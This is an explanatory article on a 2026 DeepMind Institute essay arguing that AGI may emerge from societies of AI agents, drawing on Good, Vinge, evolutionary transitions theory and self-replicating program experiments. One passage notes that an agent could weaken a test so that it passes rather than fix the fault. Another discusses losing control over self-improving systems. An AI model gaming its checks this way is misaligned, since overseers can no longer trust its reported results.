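# "Artificial symbiotic intelligence": the DeepMind Institute's case that the next intelligence explosion will be social

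## The essay and the single-mind picture it rejects

*Artificial symbiotic intelligence: Agents, AGI and the orchestration of many minds* is an essay by Benjamin Bratton, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika, which the DeepMind Institute published on 24 September 2026. Bratton and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, may arrive through societies of AI agents rather than as the one very capable mind that many writers have pictured. These agents would work with one another and with people, and their joint abilities would exceed those of any single model. Bratton and colleagues reason that the great transitions in the history of life, from many-celled organisms to human culture, were highly social, and they expect the next "intelligence explosion" to be social too. People would then have to learn how to organise,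 govern and live inside such networks.

The claim about AGI is hedged with "may", but the claim that the next intelligence explosion "will be no different" from the earlier transitions has no hedge. A reader can accept that societies of agents are one plausible route to AGI and still doubt the second claim, which depends on how far evolutionary history applies to machines.

All three authors work at or with Google. Bratton, a philosopher of technology at the University of California, San Diego, is a visiting researcher with Paradigms of Intelligence, a Google research team. Agüera y Arcas founded that team and is a vice president and fellow at Google and chief technology officer of its Technology & Society division. Manyika is a senior vice president and president of Research, Labs, Technology & Society. The essay continues work they had begun in smaller groups. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika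 wrote *AI Is Evolving* for the magazine *Noema*, about what advances in AI imply about the nature of intelligence. In March 2026, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas joined the sociologist James Evans in a five-page paper, *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), which argues directly against the single-mind picture.

### The DeepMind Institute

The Institute launched on 16 September 2026, eight days before the essay came out, as a forum where researchers from Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind and elsewhere could write about the effects of AGI on society. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that it aims to make complex academic research accessible to the public and to show the diversity of opinion among researchers. Its three directors are Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its Chief AGI Scientist,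 who is also the Institute's managing editor; Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of the laboratory; and Manyika. The first essays covered economic policy, the monitoring of AI models' written reasoning, and what a good future might look like.

In their introductory essay, the directors wrote that contributors "will not always agree" and would probably change their minds as evidence came in. According to the DeepMind Institute's home page, its pieces are "conversation starters" that reflect their authors' ideas, not Google's official view. Because a director is among its authors, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* is good evidence of what some senior people at Google think, but it does not commit the company to those views.

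The directors also allowed for the older picture. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that they named cybersecurity and biological risks as present concerns, and added a possible loss of control over future self-improving systems. That last worry comes from I. J. Good's 1965 argument, as does the essay's talk of an "intelligence explosion".

### The basic terms

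Bergmann and Downie (2024) note in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, an introduction written for IBM, that researchers have never agreed on what would count as AGI. Their definition requires AI to match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task. The Institute's directors define AGI as a system that shows all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They said that today's systems still fail at some basic tasks, but they expected those gaps to close soon. Legg told the *Financial Times* that it was too early to declare AGI achieved. The looser definition, which covers "most cognitive tasks", is closer to how people in the field commonly use the term.

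The essay's thesis depends on what "system" means in these definitions. Suppose that a hundred agents and the software connecting them can together do everything a capable person can, though no single agent can. This is AGI if the whole arrangement counts as one system, but not if only a single trained model counts, in which case no society of agents could ever qualify. Bratton and colleagues plainly mean the wider reading. But almost any group of specialists can do more than one of its members, so a thesis that said only this would be true but dull. A more interesting claim, which could be tested, is that a society of agents outperforms the best single model available at the time, given similar resources.

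Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the next step beyond AGI. Fourteen Google DeepMind researchers, including Legg, define it in a 57-page position paper, *From AGI to ASI*. As the newsletter sensemaker summarises the definition in *After AGI*, ASI is a system, or a collective of systems, that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of human experts across almost all domains of human interest. The comparison is with an organisation, whereas for AGI it was with a single person. Mentat's *DeepMind argues against the singularity* reads the definition as one that a coordinated swarm of agents could meet even if each agent were no better than a person. The idea that superintelligence might be a group was therefore already present in work from Google DeepMind, and it does not depend on any analogy with evolution. Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, a later essay for the Institute,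 uses ASI in the same sense and treats better coordination among agents as one of four routes to it. In both works, ASI means artificial superintelligence, not the "artificial symbiotic intelligence" of the September title.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools and a memory. For example, an agent might receive a fault report, search the code, run tests and try again when they fail, whereas a chatbot that answers one question and stops is hardly an agent. An agent is usually built around a language model, which is a network trained to continue text. The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software, rules and procedures around the model that divide the work, control what information each model receives, and pass on the results. Orchestration means assigning tasks among agents and people and combining what they produce.

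For example, an online shop might charge the wrong tax on orders customers send abroad, and the owner might ask for a fix.

1. One agent reads the complaints and the code, traces the fault to a single function, and writes a test that fails for as long as the fault remains.
2. A second agent receives the function and the test, and rewrites the function until the test passes.
3. A third agent receives the new code without the second agent's explanation of it. It runs all the shop's other tests and looks for damage elsewhere, in the refunds for instance. If it finds any, the code goes back to the second agent with a report.
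4. A human programmer reads the change and the reports, and decides whether it goes live.

The three agents may all run on the same model, but the scaffold gives them different instructions, access to information and permissions. It also contains rules that are easy to overlook. One might forbid the second agent from editing the test, since otherwise the agent could weaken the test until it passed instead of fixing the fault. Another might send the job to the programmer after five failed rounds. Changing either rule can make the system work better or worse without any change to the model.

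Products of this kind are already on sale. Google's programming tool Antigravity, for example, has a feature called Teamwork Preview that coordinates several agents to write software, translate websites and build 3D models (Fraga, 2026, *Google quer transformar uma única instrução em uma equipe inteira de agentes*, "Google wants to turn a single instruction into a whole team of agents").

Bratton and colleagues use the vocabulary more broadly than most engineers would. In passages from the essay that the governance adviser Neely (2026) quotes in *Agent networks*, they describe an agent as something that "appears singular, but is a multitude", because its models, memories and tools come together temporarily and regroup as the context changes. They also hold that no single agent contains a network's intelligence, which lies instead in the scaffold, with its procedures, its precedents and its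 ways of correcting mistakes. On that view, even the second agent in the tax example is a small society. The description is fair as engineering, but it means that whether a system counts as one mind or many depends partly on where an observer chooses to draw the line.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The classic statement of the single-mind picture is in "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", a long 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German ciphers during the Second World War. Most of the paper is about how meaning and memory might work in brains and machines, and the argument takes up only a few sentences. Its steps are as follows.

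1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any human being, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", and held that it would leave human intelligence far behind.
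5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, and he expected it to rely on a very large artificial neural network. Nobody built one by then, but his expectation about neural networks has been right so far.

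The argument is weakest between its third step and its fourth. That a machine can design a better one does not settle how much better, or whether the gains continue. If each generation designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, capability doubles about every seven generations and grows without limit. But if improvements become harder to find, and the gains halve each time from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it began, even though every machine still designs a better one, as Good said. The argument therefore needs the premise that greater intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create intelligence. Good did not argue for this premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers stated in 2010.

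The pace of improvement also depends on how long each redesign takes. If the first takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an endless series of redesigns fits into two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). The same gains could take generations if every redesign needs a new factory.

A second difficulty, which makes room for the social view, is that Good's definition measures the machine against the cleverest individual. It takes thousands of specialists to design a modern computer chip, along with suppliers, test laboratories and decades of written procedure. A machine could surpass each of those specialists and still fall short of the industry as a whole, in which case step three does not follow. A defender of Good can reply that many copies of the machine could divide the work. The reply works, but it turns the single machine into an organisation.

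The rest of Good's argument doesn't depend on there being only one mind. It requires only that the designer be able to improve the designer, so replacing "machine" with "a society of agents" makes it no stronger or weaker. An intelligence explosion among many agents is therefore conceivable, and a reader persuaded by the essay that AGI will be plural has no reason yet to expect it to be slow.

### Vinge's singularity

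Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its most famous name, the singularity. In "The Coming Technological Singularity", a paper for a 1993 symposium co-sponsored by NASA, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He adopted Good's loop and added a claim about pace. Animals adapt by natural selection, he argued, but humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can model the world and test ideas in their heads. He expected minds greater than ours to bring another such jump, so that changes people thought would take centuries would happen in far less time. He chose the word "singularity" because earlier ways of understanding the world would fail at that point, leaving people unable to predict what came after.

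The thirty years ended in 2023. Vinge had also written that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and that longer period has not yet ended.

Vinge fits the single-mind picture less neatly than his reputation suggests. He listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users; interfaces so close that a person and a computer jointly count as superhuman; and biological improvement of the human brain. The second and third combine people with machines, and the second is fairly close to what Bratton and colleagues describe. But Vinge's network wakes up as a single entity with a point of view, whereas theirs can stay a crowd.

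In the March paper, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas therefore criticize a simplified version of Good's and Vinge's ideas, in which a lone mind bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence. They call this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption", namely that intelligence comes in single units. Good's feedback loop can survive that objection, but his remedy is harder to defend. He asked for one docile machine that would explain how to control it, and in a network whose abilities lie in the scaffold, no single agent may be able to explain this.

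## How biologists explain the major evolutionary transitions

Bratton and colleagues describe the great transitions in the history of life as highly social, drawing on a theory that the evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry put forward in 1995. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry wanted to explain why some lineages had become so much more complex over 3.5 billion years, since natural selection does not generally favor complexity and bacteria still flourish. They argued that much of the increase came in a few large steps. In most of these, units that had reproduced separately became parts of a larger unit that reproduced as a whole. In this sense, a human body is a society of cells, each descended from a merger of microbes.

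*The major evolutionary transitions* (Szathmáry and Maynard Smith, 1995) combines two ideas. The first is a loss of independence, in which entities that could once replicate alone become able to replicate only inside a larger unit. The second is a change in how living things store and pass on information, as happened with the genetic code and, much later, with language. Some transitions have both features and some have only one. The biologist David Queller remarked in 1997 that the two men had in effect written two books, one about inheritance and one about cooperation. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, accepts that description but doesn't consider it a flaw in the work, since he would be surprised if all of evolution's largest achievements followed the same pattern.

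His revision shortened the list from eight transitions, as *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets them out, to seven.

| 1995 | 2015 |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules come together in compartments | Protocells, now including chromosomes |
| Independent genes join into chromosomes | Part of the origin of protocells |
| DNA and protein take over from RNA | The genetic code and translation, and with them the first bacteria-like cells |
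| Complex cells with a nucleus (eukaryotes) arise from simpler ones (prokaryotes) | Eukaryotic cells, now including sex |
| Sexual populations arise from asexual ones | Part of the origin of eukaryotic cells |
| No entry | Plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae carry out photosynthesis |
| Animals, plants and fungi arise from single-celled ancestors | Multicellularity |
| Colonies arise from solitary animals | Animal societies with non-breeding castes |
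| Human societies arise from primate societies | Societies with natural language |

Szathmáry stopped counting sex as a separate transition, partly because a mating pair does not become a component of anything larger or give birth to other mating pairs. He also added a class of "limited" transitions, such as the one that produced lichens, which have the usual features but never led to a great variety of descendants.

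Other biologists prefer a stricter list. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) count only changes that produce a new kind of individual. For a group to count as one, its parts must be unable to replicate without it, and they must conflict so little that the group behaves like a single organism. This definition excludes the genetic code, sex and language.

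Queller also divided the transitions into two kinds. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together, as cells do in an animal. They benefit at first from their numbers and specialise later. In an egalitarian transition, different units come together, as microbes did in the first eukaryotic cell, and their abilities complement each other from the start. The two kinds also differ in whether some units can give up reproducing. A skin cell doesn't need to pass on its genes itself because the animal's eggs or sperm carry the same genes. In a lichen, which combines a fungus with an alga, both partners must keep reproducing because neither can produce the other's cells.

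### How cells acquired mitochondria

Symbiogenesis, the origin of a new kind of organism through the lasting merger of different ones, is a much older idea than the theory of transitions. Its best-known advocate, the American biologist Lynn Margulis, made her case in *On the Origin of Mitosing Cells* (1967), published under an earlier surname, Sagan. She credited predecessors going back to 1910 and quoted a 1925 textbook by E. B. Wilson, who supposed that many readers would find such speculation "too fantastic for present mention in polite biological society". Margulis fitted the idea to what biochemists had learned since then and suggested experiments to test it.

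Her main example was the mitochondrion, the compartment where a cell uses oxygen to release energy from food. The account below includes later findings.

1. Some microbes began to give off oxygen as a by-product of photosynthesis. Oxygen was dangerous to many other microbes, which had to adapt or retreat to places without it.
2. A microbe that could not use oxygen swallowed a smaller one that could, and did not digest it.
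3. The guest extracted more energy from the host's food than the host could by itself, while the host supplied food and shelter. Hosts that kept their guests left more descendants, and passed the guests on when they divided.
4. The guest lost genes that it no longer needed, and others moved into the host's DNA. Human mitochondria retain only 37 genes, and import more than a thousand kinds of protein that the rest of the cell makes.
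5. By then neither partner could live alone. The guest's descendants reached the next generation only if the whole cell reproduced.

Most scientists now accept that mitochondria and plastids began as captured bacteria, according to *Lynn Margulis and the origin of the eukaryotes*. Both still contain DNA that resembles bacterial DNA. Margulis also proposed a third merger, in which a swimming, corkscrew-shaped bacterium became the flagellum, the whip-like structure that many cells use to move. Biologists did not accept that part of her theory because it lacked compelling evidence, according to *Lynn Margulis and the endosymbiont hypothesis* (2017). Symbiogenesis is therefore well established for mitochondria and plastids, but it isn't a general explanation of how cells became complex.

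Biologists still dispute how much the mitochondrial merger itself achieved. On one view, it made the rest of the complex cell possible, because mitochondria supplied so much more energy per gene that cells could maintain far larger genomes. In *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025) tested the order of events by building dated family trees for 135 groups of genes. When a genome acquires a second copy of a gene, the two copies slowly diverge, so the differences between them give a rough date for the duplication. The team infers that the merger was under way by about 2.2 billion years ago, and that 85 per cent of the duplications on the host's side had happened before it. The host, an archaeon (a single-celled organism from a branch of life distinct from bacteria), already had an internal skeleton, a system of membranes and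 a nucleus.

They also note that the oceans stayed largely without oxygen for more than a billion years, which is hard to reconcile with the first step in Margulis's account. The partners may at first have lived on each other's waste products instead.

*Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* (2026) gives the evidence for the opposite view. Biologists have never found a living eukaryote whose ancestors lacked mitochondria, though they might expect to if complex cells had flourished for long without mitochondria. But the intermediate forms may have died out, so this evidence is weaker than a direct date would be. If Kay and colleagues are right, the merger was slow and added a powerful component to a cell that was already complex. They date the last common ancestor of all living eukaryotes to between 1.80 and 1.67 billion years ago, at least 400 million years after the merger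 began.

### How cells became bodies

Multicellular life has arisen more than twenty times, by Szathmáry's count, though only plants, animals and fungi produced spectacular forms. It usually begins when a cell divides and its daughters stay attached, as do the cells they produce in turn. The clump may benefit simply from being large, for instance because a predator can no longer swallow it.

The biologist William Ratcliff and his colleagues reproduced this first step with brewer's yeast in 2012. Each day they let tubes of yeast stand briefly and kept only the cells that had sunk to the bottom, which favoured clumps because clumps sink faster. Within sixty days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations. The clusters grew because daughter cells stayed attached to their mothers, rather than because unrelated cells stuck together.

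Division of labour comes next. In some relatives of the green alga *Volvox*, large cells reproduce while small ones beat their flagella to keep the colony afloat. West and colleagues explain that specialising tends to be beneficial when returns accelerate, meaning that each extra hour on a task yields more than the hour before. Suppose two cells each have one unit of time to spend on two tasks, and a task's output is the square of the time a cell spends on it. If both cells split their time equally, they produce ¼ + ¼ = ½ a unit from each task. If each cell does a different task, they produce 1 unit from each. But if output is the square root of time, two generalists produce about 1.4 units from each task, while two specialists still produce only 1.

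In most animals, the last step is that all cells except eggs and sperm lose the ability to start a new body. Each new body grows from one fertilised egg, so its cells begin with the same genes.

Cells can also form a body by gathering. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as separate amoebae until food runs out, when thousands of them crawl together and form a stalk, whose cells die, with spores on top. Where several strains mix, a strain that contributes less than its share to the stalk leaves more spores, so natural selection favours cheating. West and colleagues found that gathering has only produced temporary bodies, from which cells can return to living alone. Every lineage with permanent bodies began with cells that stayed together after dividing.

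### Hamilton's rule

It isn't obvious why a stalk cell, or a worker bee, should give up its own reproduction. A gene that makes its bearer help others ought to lose out to a gene that accepts help and gives nothing. The British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964 when it does not. Help can spread by natural selection if

rb > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper loses, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Roughly speaking, r measures how much likelier the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the helper's genes. It is 1 for clones, 0.5 for full siblings, 0.125 for first cousins and 0 for strangers.

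Suppose that b = 3 and c = 2. Selection favors helping a clone, because rb is 3, which is greater than c, but not a full sibling, because rb is then only 1.5. With these values of b and c, relatedness must be above two-thirds for selection to favor helping. If c stays at 2, selection favors helping a full sibling only when b is above 4.

The result changes when a young animal helps its mother breed. The extra young are its siblings, related to it by 0.5, as its own offspring would be. Three siblings gained are worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and two offspring lost are worth 2 × 0.5 = 1, so natural selection now favors the same help. But if the mother takes a new mate for each brood, the young are half-siblings, and the gain falls to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, less than the 1 lost. This fits the record West and colleagues describe, in which insect societies with non-breeding workers arose only where mothers kept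 one mate for life or reproduced without sex. Queens that mate with many males, as honeybee queens do, evolved later.

West and colleagues also argue that satisfying Hamilton's rule is not enough for a transition. The rule predicts when animals will help one another, but many animals do so while still competing hard. For a group to become an individual, its members must have almost nothing left to compete over. A larger benefit can make up for low relatedness in Hamilton's inequality, but it can't remove the conflict of interest. This may be why many birds that help at the nest have never evolved anything like a honeybee colony.

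Some biologists dispute that relatedness drives the process. In *The evolution of eusociality*, Nowak and colleagues (2010) pointed out that close relatedness is common in nature while societies with non-breeding castes are rare. They offered a mathematical model in which relatedness was not the cause. More than a hundred biologists signed a reply in 2011, and other researchers later examined a wider range of such models and found that relatedness did matter. The rarity of these societies shows only that relatedness is not enough by itself, which Hamilton's rule already implies because it also includes b and c.

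Some groups suppress the conflict that remains among relatives. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which would become males, but other workers destroy these eggs so reliably that few workers try. Stingless bees of the genus *Melipona* suppress conflict less well. Between 5 and 14 per cent of individuals compete to become queens, although the colony needs hardly any, and their labour is lost.

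### Partners that share no genes

Hamilton's rule cannot explain the mitochondrion, because the host and its symbiont came from different branches of life. Their relatedness, r, is zero, so rb is also zero and cannot exceed the cost, however large the benefit, b. Unrelated partners need another way for the benefits of helping to return to the helper.

A shared route to the next generation can align the interests of a host and its guests. A bacterium that passes only from a host to the host's own offspring can multiply in the long run only if its host does, so harming the host harms its own prospects. Relatedness among the guests still matters. Unless they all belong to a single clone, a strain that contributes little can live off the work of the others.

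Szathmáry's model of the earliest cells shows how reproducing together can preserve even a weak partner. In the model, a droplet needs two kinds of gene, one of which copies itself faster. Without a counteracting process, the fast gene would crowd out the other inside each droplet. But droplets divide, and chance gives their daughters different mixtures. A droplet with six fast genes and two slow ones may leave one daughter with four fast genes and no slow ones, and another with two of each. The balanced daughter grows better and divides sooner, so selection among droplets restores the balance lost to competition within them. Chromosomes later strengthened this arrangement by joining genes end to end, so that a cell copies them all together.

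When partners must find each other in each generation, a host can use sanctions, punishing partners that don't cooperate. Bean plants house bacteria in their roots that turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues surrounded some soybean roots with a gas mixture containing almost no nitrogen, so the bacteria there could make almost no fertiliser. The plants seem to have cut the oxygen supply to those roots, and the bacteria left about half as many descendants. Sanctions can thus make cooperation between strangers worthwhile. But West and colleagues doubt that sanctions can suppress competition enough for a full transition, and beans and their bacteria can still live without each other.

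Even mitochondria do not fully share the cell's evolutionary interests. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through their seeds but not their pollen, so a mitochondrial gene that stops a plant from making pollen and diverts the resources to seeds can spread while making the plant's other genes less likely to be passed on. Breeders call this loss of pollen male sterility.

### Cancer and the failure of cooperation

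The cells of a body grown from one cell start with the highest possible relatedness, r = 1. Relatedness then falls because cells make copying errors each time they divide. If an error makes a cell divide more often or ignore a signal to die, its descendants multiply and crowd out their neighbours. Natural selection is then acting among the cells of the body, and the result is cancer.

In 2015, Athena Aktipis and colleagues described cancer as cheating on the rules that hold a body together. Cells in a healthy body limit their own division, die when they are damaged or no longer needed, do their specialised jobs, share resources and maintain the tissue around them. Tumour cells break each of these rules: they multiply without limit, fail to die when they should, lose their specialised form, draw in extra blood vessels and damage the surrounding tissue. Other animals and plants have similar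 growths, so the problem seems to come with multicellular life rather than being peculiar to humans.

Evolution has limited the problem but not removed it. Damaged cells destroy themselves, and the immune system kills many that don't. Elephants, which have far more cells than people, carry about twenty copies of a gene that helps trigger the self-destruction of damaged cells, while a human genome has one. The most effective protection is that each generation starts again from a single cell. A tumour normally dies with its host, however much it has grown, because its cells can't get into the egg. The exceptions show how important this barrier is. For example, a facial cancer of Tasmanian devils spreads from animal to animal through bites and has killed most of the wild population.

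### Large groups and large brains

People cooperate with strangers on a scale that genetic relatedness cannot explain. Two other explanations often come up in discussions of social intelligence.

The first is the social brain hypothesis of the British anthropologist Robin Dunbar. Monkeys and apes live in groups where it helps to know who is allied with whom, and Dunbar proposed that keeping track of these relationships was what favoured large brains. In papers of 1992 and 1993 he compared 36 groups of related primate species. He measured the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, as a ratio (R) to the rest of the brain, and found that mean group size (N) rose with it:

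log₁₀ N = 0.093 + 3.389 × log₁₀ R

The human ratio is about 4.1, which gives N ≈ 148. "Dunbar's number", the claim that a person can maintain about 150 stable relationships, comes from this estimate. Dunbar found groups of about that size among hunter-gatherers, in farming villages and in armies. He also suggested that language replaced grooming as the way to maintain bonds, because a person can talk to several others at once but groom only one.

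Patrik Lindenfors and colleagues recalculated the number in 2021 with newer data and methods that account for how closely species are related. One method gave averages between 69 and 109, and the other between 16 and 42. The 95 per cent ranges ran from 4 to 520 and from 2 to 336, so wide that the researchers thought it futile to name any figure.

Researchers have also proposed alternatives to the hypothesis. Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported in 2017 that diet predicted brain size across more than 140 primate species, while group size did not. Fruit-eaters tended to have larger brains than leaf-eaters. A year later Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner modelled the energy that a growing brain needs. In their model, human-sized brains evolved when about 60 per cent of the challenges came from the environment, 30 per cent from cooperation and 10 per cent from competition between groups.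 Dunbar and his colleague Susanne Shultz replied to the dietary evidence that a rich diet provides the energy for a large brain but does not explain what the brain is for. That distinction is reasonable, and group size is a crude measure of social life, but the evidence no longer supports the simple claim that living in larger groups made primates intelligent.

### The cultural ratchet

The American psychologist Michael Tomasello asked why human skills accumulate. Chimpanzees have local traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but these change little over generations. Human tools improve because people copy a technique faithfully, someone modifies it, and the next generation starts from the modified version. Tomasello compared this with a ratchet, which turns forward and doesn't slip back. The process needs faithful copying as well as inventiveness, because otherwise each improvement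 is lost when its inventor dies.

Lewis Dean and colleagues tested the idea in 2012 with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. After about thirty hours with the box in each group, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage, and no capuchin monkey reached it. In five of eight groups of young children, at least two children did. The successful children taught and imitated one another and shared their rewards, while the chimpanzees and capuchins did little or none of this.

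Later work has weakened the claim that only people can learn socially what they couldn't have invented alone. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues trained bumblebees to open a two-step box whose first step earned no reward. Untrained bees never solved it on their own, even with up to 24 days to try, but some learned it by watching a trained bee. Nobody has seen bees build one improvement on another, however. The difference between people and other animals may therefore lie less in copying than in how long they keep improving on what they copy, with teaching and language to sustain the process.

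### Is human society a transition?

Human society is not a major transition by the strict definition. West and colleagues list humans among the species that have made no such transition. Humans meet neither condition, they argue, because people can have children outside the group they were born in and compete within it. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025) cites human society as a standard example of an entry on the 1995 list that does not belong with the others.

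Szathmáry partly agrees, conceding that families and local groups are too short-lived for a transition in the purely biological sense, but he thinks that human society qualifies in another way. Language can transmit an unlimited range of ideas, as DNA can encode an unlimited range of organisms, and it lets unrelated people negotiate who will do what, which no other animal can do. Grandmothers, who no longer bear children but help to raise their grandchildren, are a little like a non-breeding caste. Customs can also spread when the groups that hold them prosper or when others imitate them, so selection acts on whole cultures. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (Carmel, Shavit and colleagues, 2023), which Szathmáry co-authored, leaves open whether society already is a higher-level individual or may become one.

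Much of this disagreement is about what has to reproduce. If it is people, the strict view is right, because people can leave their society and raise a family elsewhere, while a liver cell cannot leave the body and reproduce on its own. If it is customs and institutions, Szathmáry has a stronger case, although they pass between groups so freely that he compares them to bacteria exchanging genes. Bratton and colleagues do not distinguish between these two kinds of reproduction when they describe transitions "from multicellularity to cultural evolution", and a comparison with networks of people and AI could be based on either.

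Szathmáry also makes only modest claims about what the theory can predict. He thinks biologists could recognise a transition in progress if they saw separately reproducing units join, gain from working together and develop some new form of inheritance. But they could tell only from its later history whether it was a major transition or a limited one, as with lichens. He claims that the theory can explain past transitions, which is a much weaker claim than the forecast that the next intelligence explosion "will be no different".

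## From living cells to software: symbiosis applied to AI, 2023 to 2026

Agüera y Arcas claims much more for the theory of transitions than Szathmáry does. He believes that mergers drive the growth of complexity wherever there is computation, in cells or in software, and that AI is the latest such merger. His evidence begins with an experiment reported in *Computational Life* (2024), in which he, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a computer's memory with random programs and waited to see whether any would start to copy themselves.

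### A soup of random programs

Most earlier experiments of this kind began with a self-copying program that the researchers had written. In one, Tierra, some of the program's descendants became parasites on the others. The 2024 team wanted to observe how self-copying begins.

They adapted Brainfuck, a programming language so minimal that people find it very hard to use. In their version, called BFF, each program is a "tape" of 64 bytes. Ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, which move two heads along the tape, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, and open or close a loop. Most of the other values do nothing. A run works like this:

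1. The computer fills 131,072 tapes with random bytes.
2. It picks two tapes at random and joins them end to end.
3. It runs the joined tape as one program, for at most 8,192 steps. Instructions and data share the tape, so the program can overwrite itself and its partner.
4. It cuts the tape in half, returns both halves to the soup and carries on with other pairs. In the standard setting it also changes a few bytes at random.

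Nothing in the system rewards copying, but a tape that writes itself over its partner leaves two copies where there was one, and each can then overwrite another tape. One replicator that arose in the soup did this with a short loop: move the write head one place left, copy a byte, move the read head one place right. The write head started at the far end of the partner's tape, so the copy came out backwards, but it still worked because the program was a palindrome.

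To detect a takeover, the team subtracted one measure of the soup from another:

H − K/n

Here H is the Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each byte value occurs. K is the length of the shortest possible description of the soup, estimated with a file compressor, and n is the soup's length. For random bytes, the difference between H and K/n is near zero. When copies of one program fill the soup, K/n falls almost to zero while H does not, so the difference jumps.

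It jumped in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. In one run the team tagged every byte with its place of origin and traced the first replicator to a single tape at about epoch 2,355.

To test whether replicators had been present by chance from the start, the team stopped 1,000 runs after 128 epochs and found a takeover in only three. When they planted a hand-written replicator at the start, it took over within 128 epochs in 22 per cent of runs. If natural replicators spread about as well as the planted one, they would have been present at the start in only about one run in seventy (0.003 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.014). Takeovers were about as common without random mutation, and still occurred in roughly half the runs when the team also fixed the order of pairings in advance. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs rewrote themselves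 and one another.

Whether self-copying code appears also depends on the programming language, so it is not inevitable wherever computation is possible. In a variant of Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. On a simulated Z80, a real microprocessor, several kinds of replicator sometimes coexisted before a better one displaced them. But in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator appeared, although one that the team planted spread readily. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. A variant of the language allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none appeared there either.

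### What the 2026 follow-up changed

The notice for a 2025 talk, Complexity Digest's *Blaise Agüera y Arcas* (2025), made the strong claim, based on such experiments, that artificial life evolves through symbiogenesis, as small replicators merge into bigger ones, rather than through random mutation and selection. In July 2026, Agüera y Arcas and his team published results that undercut part of this claim (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, *BFF*, 2026). They had built a detector that could recognise a single replicator, whereas the 2024 team could only notice when one had taken over. This let them test whether interaction between programs was a good way to find replicators in the first place. They compared the soup with a computer that just generated random tapes and tested each one.

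| Where the programs came from | Average number tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random tapes, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random tapes, using the mix of bytes that the soup wrote shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random tapes, half instructions and half inert bytes | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

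The value 64 helps because it can set the two heads exactly one tape apart, ready to copy. Gradual mutation gave a similar result. When the team changed each byte with a 1 in 100 chance per round, they found a replicator after about a million tests with the best mix of bytes, and after 440 million with all values equally likely.

The comparison slightly favors the winning mixtures, because they were tuned by people who knew which bytes were instructions. Even so, the soup's interactions contributed only a better mix of bytes to the search, and a person could improve on that mix with one simple rule.

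Knierim and colleagues also tested merging directly. They counted a merger whenever two or more neighbouring bytes were copied together for the first time, and cancelled any interaction that built on too many earlier mergers. Replicators still appeared, though somewhat later under the tightest limits that still allowed copying. But they no longer took over the soup. Merging therefore helps replicators spread, but chance is enough to produce them. The team still thinks recombining genes is powerful in living things, but no longer regards its soup as a good model of how they do it.

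In Nautilus' *In the beginning there was computation*, Agüera y Arcas also describes what happened after the first takeover in an early run he watched on his laptop. Programs began to copy whole tapes after about six million interactions, then went through several more "symbiotic" steps. The July experiments do not contradict his account of the later steps, though nobody has shown that those steps lead to anything like intelligence.

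### From self-copying code to a theory of intelligence

In September 2025 he published a general theory in the book *What Is Intelligence?* Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Life computes. Around 1950 the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that an organism able to reproduce must contain instructions for building itself, a mechanism that reads them and a way to copy them. Such a mechanism can in principle carry out any computation.
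2. Things that copy or repair themselves persist while other things decay, so self-copying computation accumulates once it has arisen.
3. When two such systems merge, their parts compute side by side, and the whole can do more than either could.
4. Partners in a symbiosis have to model each other, and Agüera y Arcas holds that intelligence consists largely of prediction. Mergers therefore tend to produce intelligence.
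5. People and machines have come to depend on each other, and AI is their newest joint product.

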